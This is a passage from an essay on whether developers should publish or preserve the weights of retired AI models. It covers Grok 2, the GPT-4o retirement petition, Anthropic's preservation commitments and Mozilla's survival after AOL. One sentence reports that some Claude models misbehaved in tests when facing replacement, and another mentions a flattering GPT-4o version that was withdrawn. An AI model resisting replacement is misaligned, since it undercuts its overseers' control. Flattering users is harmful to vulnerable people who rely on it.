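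The falling price is partly an argument for releasing old models, though, because newer, smaller models can do the same work. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Grok 2 needs eight large graphics processors, so a criminal would usually be better off with a newer, smaller model. The remaining worry is that an old model may share flaws with the successor its developer still sells.

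These points suggest that before publishing an old model, a developer should test it for each dangerous ability and compare the results with those of models that people can already download. The model's age is a rough guide to the outcome.

### GPT-4o and other retired models

Some people want the weights of old models because they miss using them. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, though developers could still use it through the API for the time being. OpenAI had tried to retire the model once before and had brought it back after users complained. It reported that only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

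Some ChatGPT users tried to build substitutes for GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The #keep4o community demanded text-only weights for the retired models. A petition to open-source GPT-4o had 1,234 signatures the day after the retirement, according to *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026), which cites Grok-1 as a precedent.

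The petitioners have a strong case if we consider only the model's ability. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.4 on Epoch's index, while gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI had already published, scored 140.8, so releasing GPT-4o's weights would probably help a criminal very little.

But GPT-4o could do a different kind of harm, as the flattering version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had shown, and a comparison of test scores would miss it. The petition describes people who relied on GPT-4o through grief, panic and sleepless nights. It may well have helped many of them, but people in that state are also the ones a flattering model could hurt most. If OpenAI published the weights, it could no longer correct the model for them.

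Anthropic keeps its old weights but does not publish them. Its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* commits the company to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic made this commitment partly because some users value particular models and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models had also misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Most speculatively, Anthropic thought models might have preferences that matter morally.

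Storing a model's weights is cheap, but keeping the model available is not. Anthropic says the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* explained that engineers have to keep old software working as everything around it changes, and that expensive processors sit idle between rare requests. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company has nonetheless kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users and, on request, to developers.

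Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but thought it would be unreasonable to ask Anthropic to publish the weights, partly because that would give away trade secrets. He also noted that the promise lasts only as long as the company does, and suggested that Anthropic arrange for somebody else to look after the weights if it shut down before they were safe to publish. This seems sensible for any closed developer. A trustee could let researchers study the old models and could still publish them later, whereas nobody can reverse a publication. The disadvantage is that outsiders would need the trustee's permission, just as they need Anthropic's now.

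### What happened when AOL left

By the time Netscape announced the source release in January 1998, Jamie Zawinski believed that Microsoft had already destroyed the market for browsers. *Key Leader of Netscape's Open Source Effort Resigns* (Afzali, 1999) quotes the resignation letter he wrote a year later, in which he said he had seen Mozilla as "a chance to jettison an escape pod". He hoped it would let the code outlast the company.

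AOL tested that hope in July 2003, when it closed the browser division. *Netscape R.I.P* (Willison, 2003) relayed reports that it had also taken the Netscape logos off the buildings. The new Mozilla Foundation had a pledge of $2 million over two years from AOL and $300,000 from the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and Red Hat and Sun Microsystems planned to contribute too. The foundation planned to have ten employees, so $2.3 million over two years came to $115,000 per person per year, which also had to cover offices and computers.

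Eich gives Kapor much of the credit for getting the $2 million out of AOL, and calls the money crucial to reaching Firefox 1.0. An open licence gave the programmers the right to carry on without AOL, but they still needed funding, which at first came mostly from AOL.

By then the project had replaced nearly all of the code Zawinski had hoped to save, but the project itself survived. In 2001 a new Netscape vice-president used a round of layoffs to eliminate Mitchell Baker's job, and was surprised to find her still running Mozilla on the following week's conference call. Eich thinks AOL couldn't have taken the code and started a rival version at that point, because most of the best programmers would have refused to go along. When AOL left, Mozilla already had leaders whose authority didn't depend on the company, and people who understood the new code.

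Firefox then began to earn money from Google, which paid Mozilla for the searches people made through the browser. By 2005 Mozilla's yearly income had passed $50 million, many times what AOL had pledged. The foundation could then pay for the browser's security work with money the browser earned, as Netscape had once done.

### Who would maintain an abandoned model?

By contrast, Grok 2 has attracted little outside support. An undated count on its download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, shows 7,813 downloads in a month but only seven fine-tuned variants. No hosting company listed there offered the model, despite 92 requests for one. Dell's catalogue of models for its servers marks xAI's *Grok 2* as deprecated and warns that it may disappear. If somebody finds a serious flaw in the model, no listed host can install a fix for many users at once.

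A foundation that had only the weights could still collect reports of flaws, fine-tune the model to correct some of them, publish filters, and keep the software that runs the model working. A staff of ten, like the one the Mozilla Foundation planned, could probably do this for several models.

Some repairs, however, require the training data. A foundation with only the weights can't filter dangerous material out of that data and retrain the model. It could train on new data, but that would produce a different model with its own flaws. A foundation that inherited a fully open model, such as OLMo, would be better placed to make these repairs because it would have the original data.

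Even with the data, training a frontier model would take a great deal of money. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is about 4 million chip-hours, which would cost $8 million at $2 an hour. This is four times AOL's pledge, without adjusting for inflation, and it covers only one successful training run, not staff or failed experiments. On Epoch's more speculative estimate for GPT-5, the same calculation gives more than $90 million.

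Firefox could earn money because people kept using it and every copy could send searches to Google. A downloaded model brings its maintainer no such income, and within a year most customers can find a better one. The hosting companies are the most likely source of funds, since they earn money from the model and would want somebody to fix it. But they would lose interest as their customers switched to better models, and the foundation would be left with the users least able to pay.

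This could soon matter for models far more popular than Grok 2. In mid-2026, Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of the year. If one closed, cloud companies could keep selling its models, but the people who knew how it had trained them might end up at different companies.

Before publishing anything, a developer could prepare for this by leaving its training records and safety tests with a trustee, along with enough money to pay a few people for several years. Those people couldn't afford to retrain a large model, but most users wouldn't need them to, because the best fix would be to switch to a newer model. Their most useful job might be to tell users when to switch.
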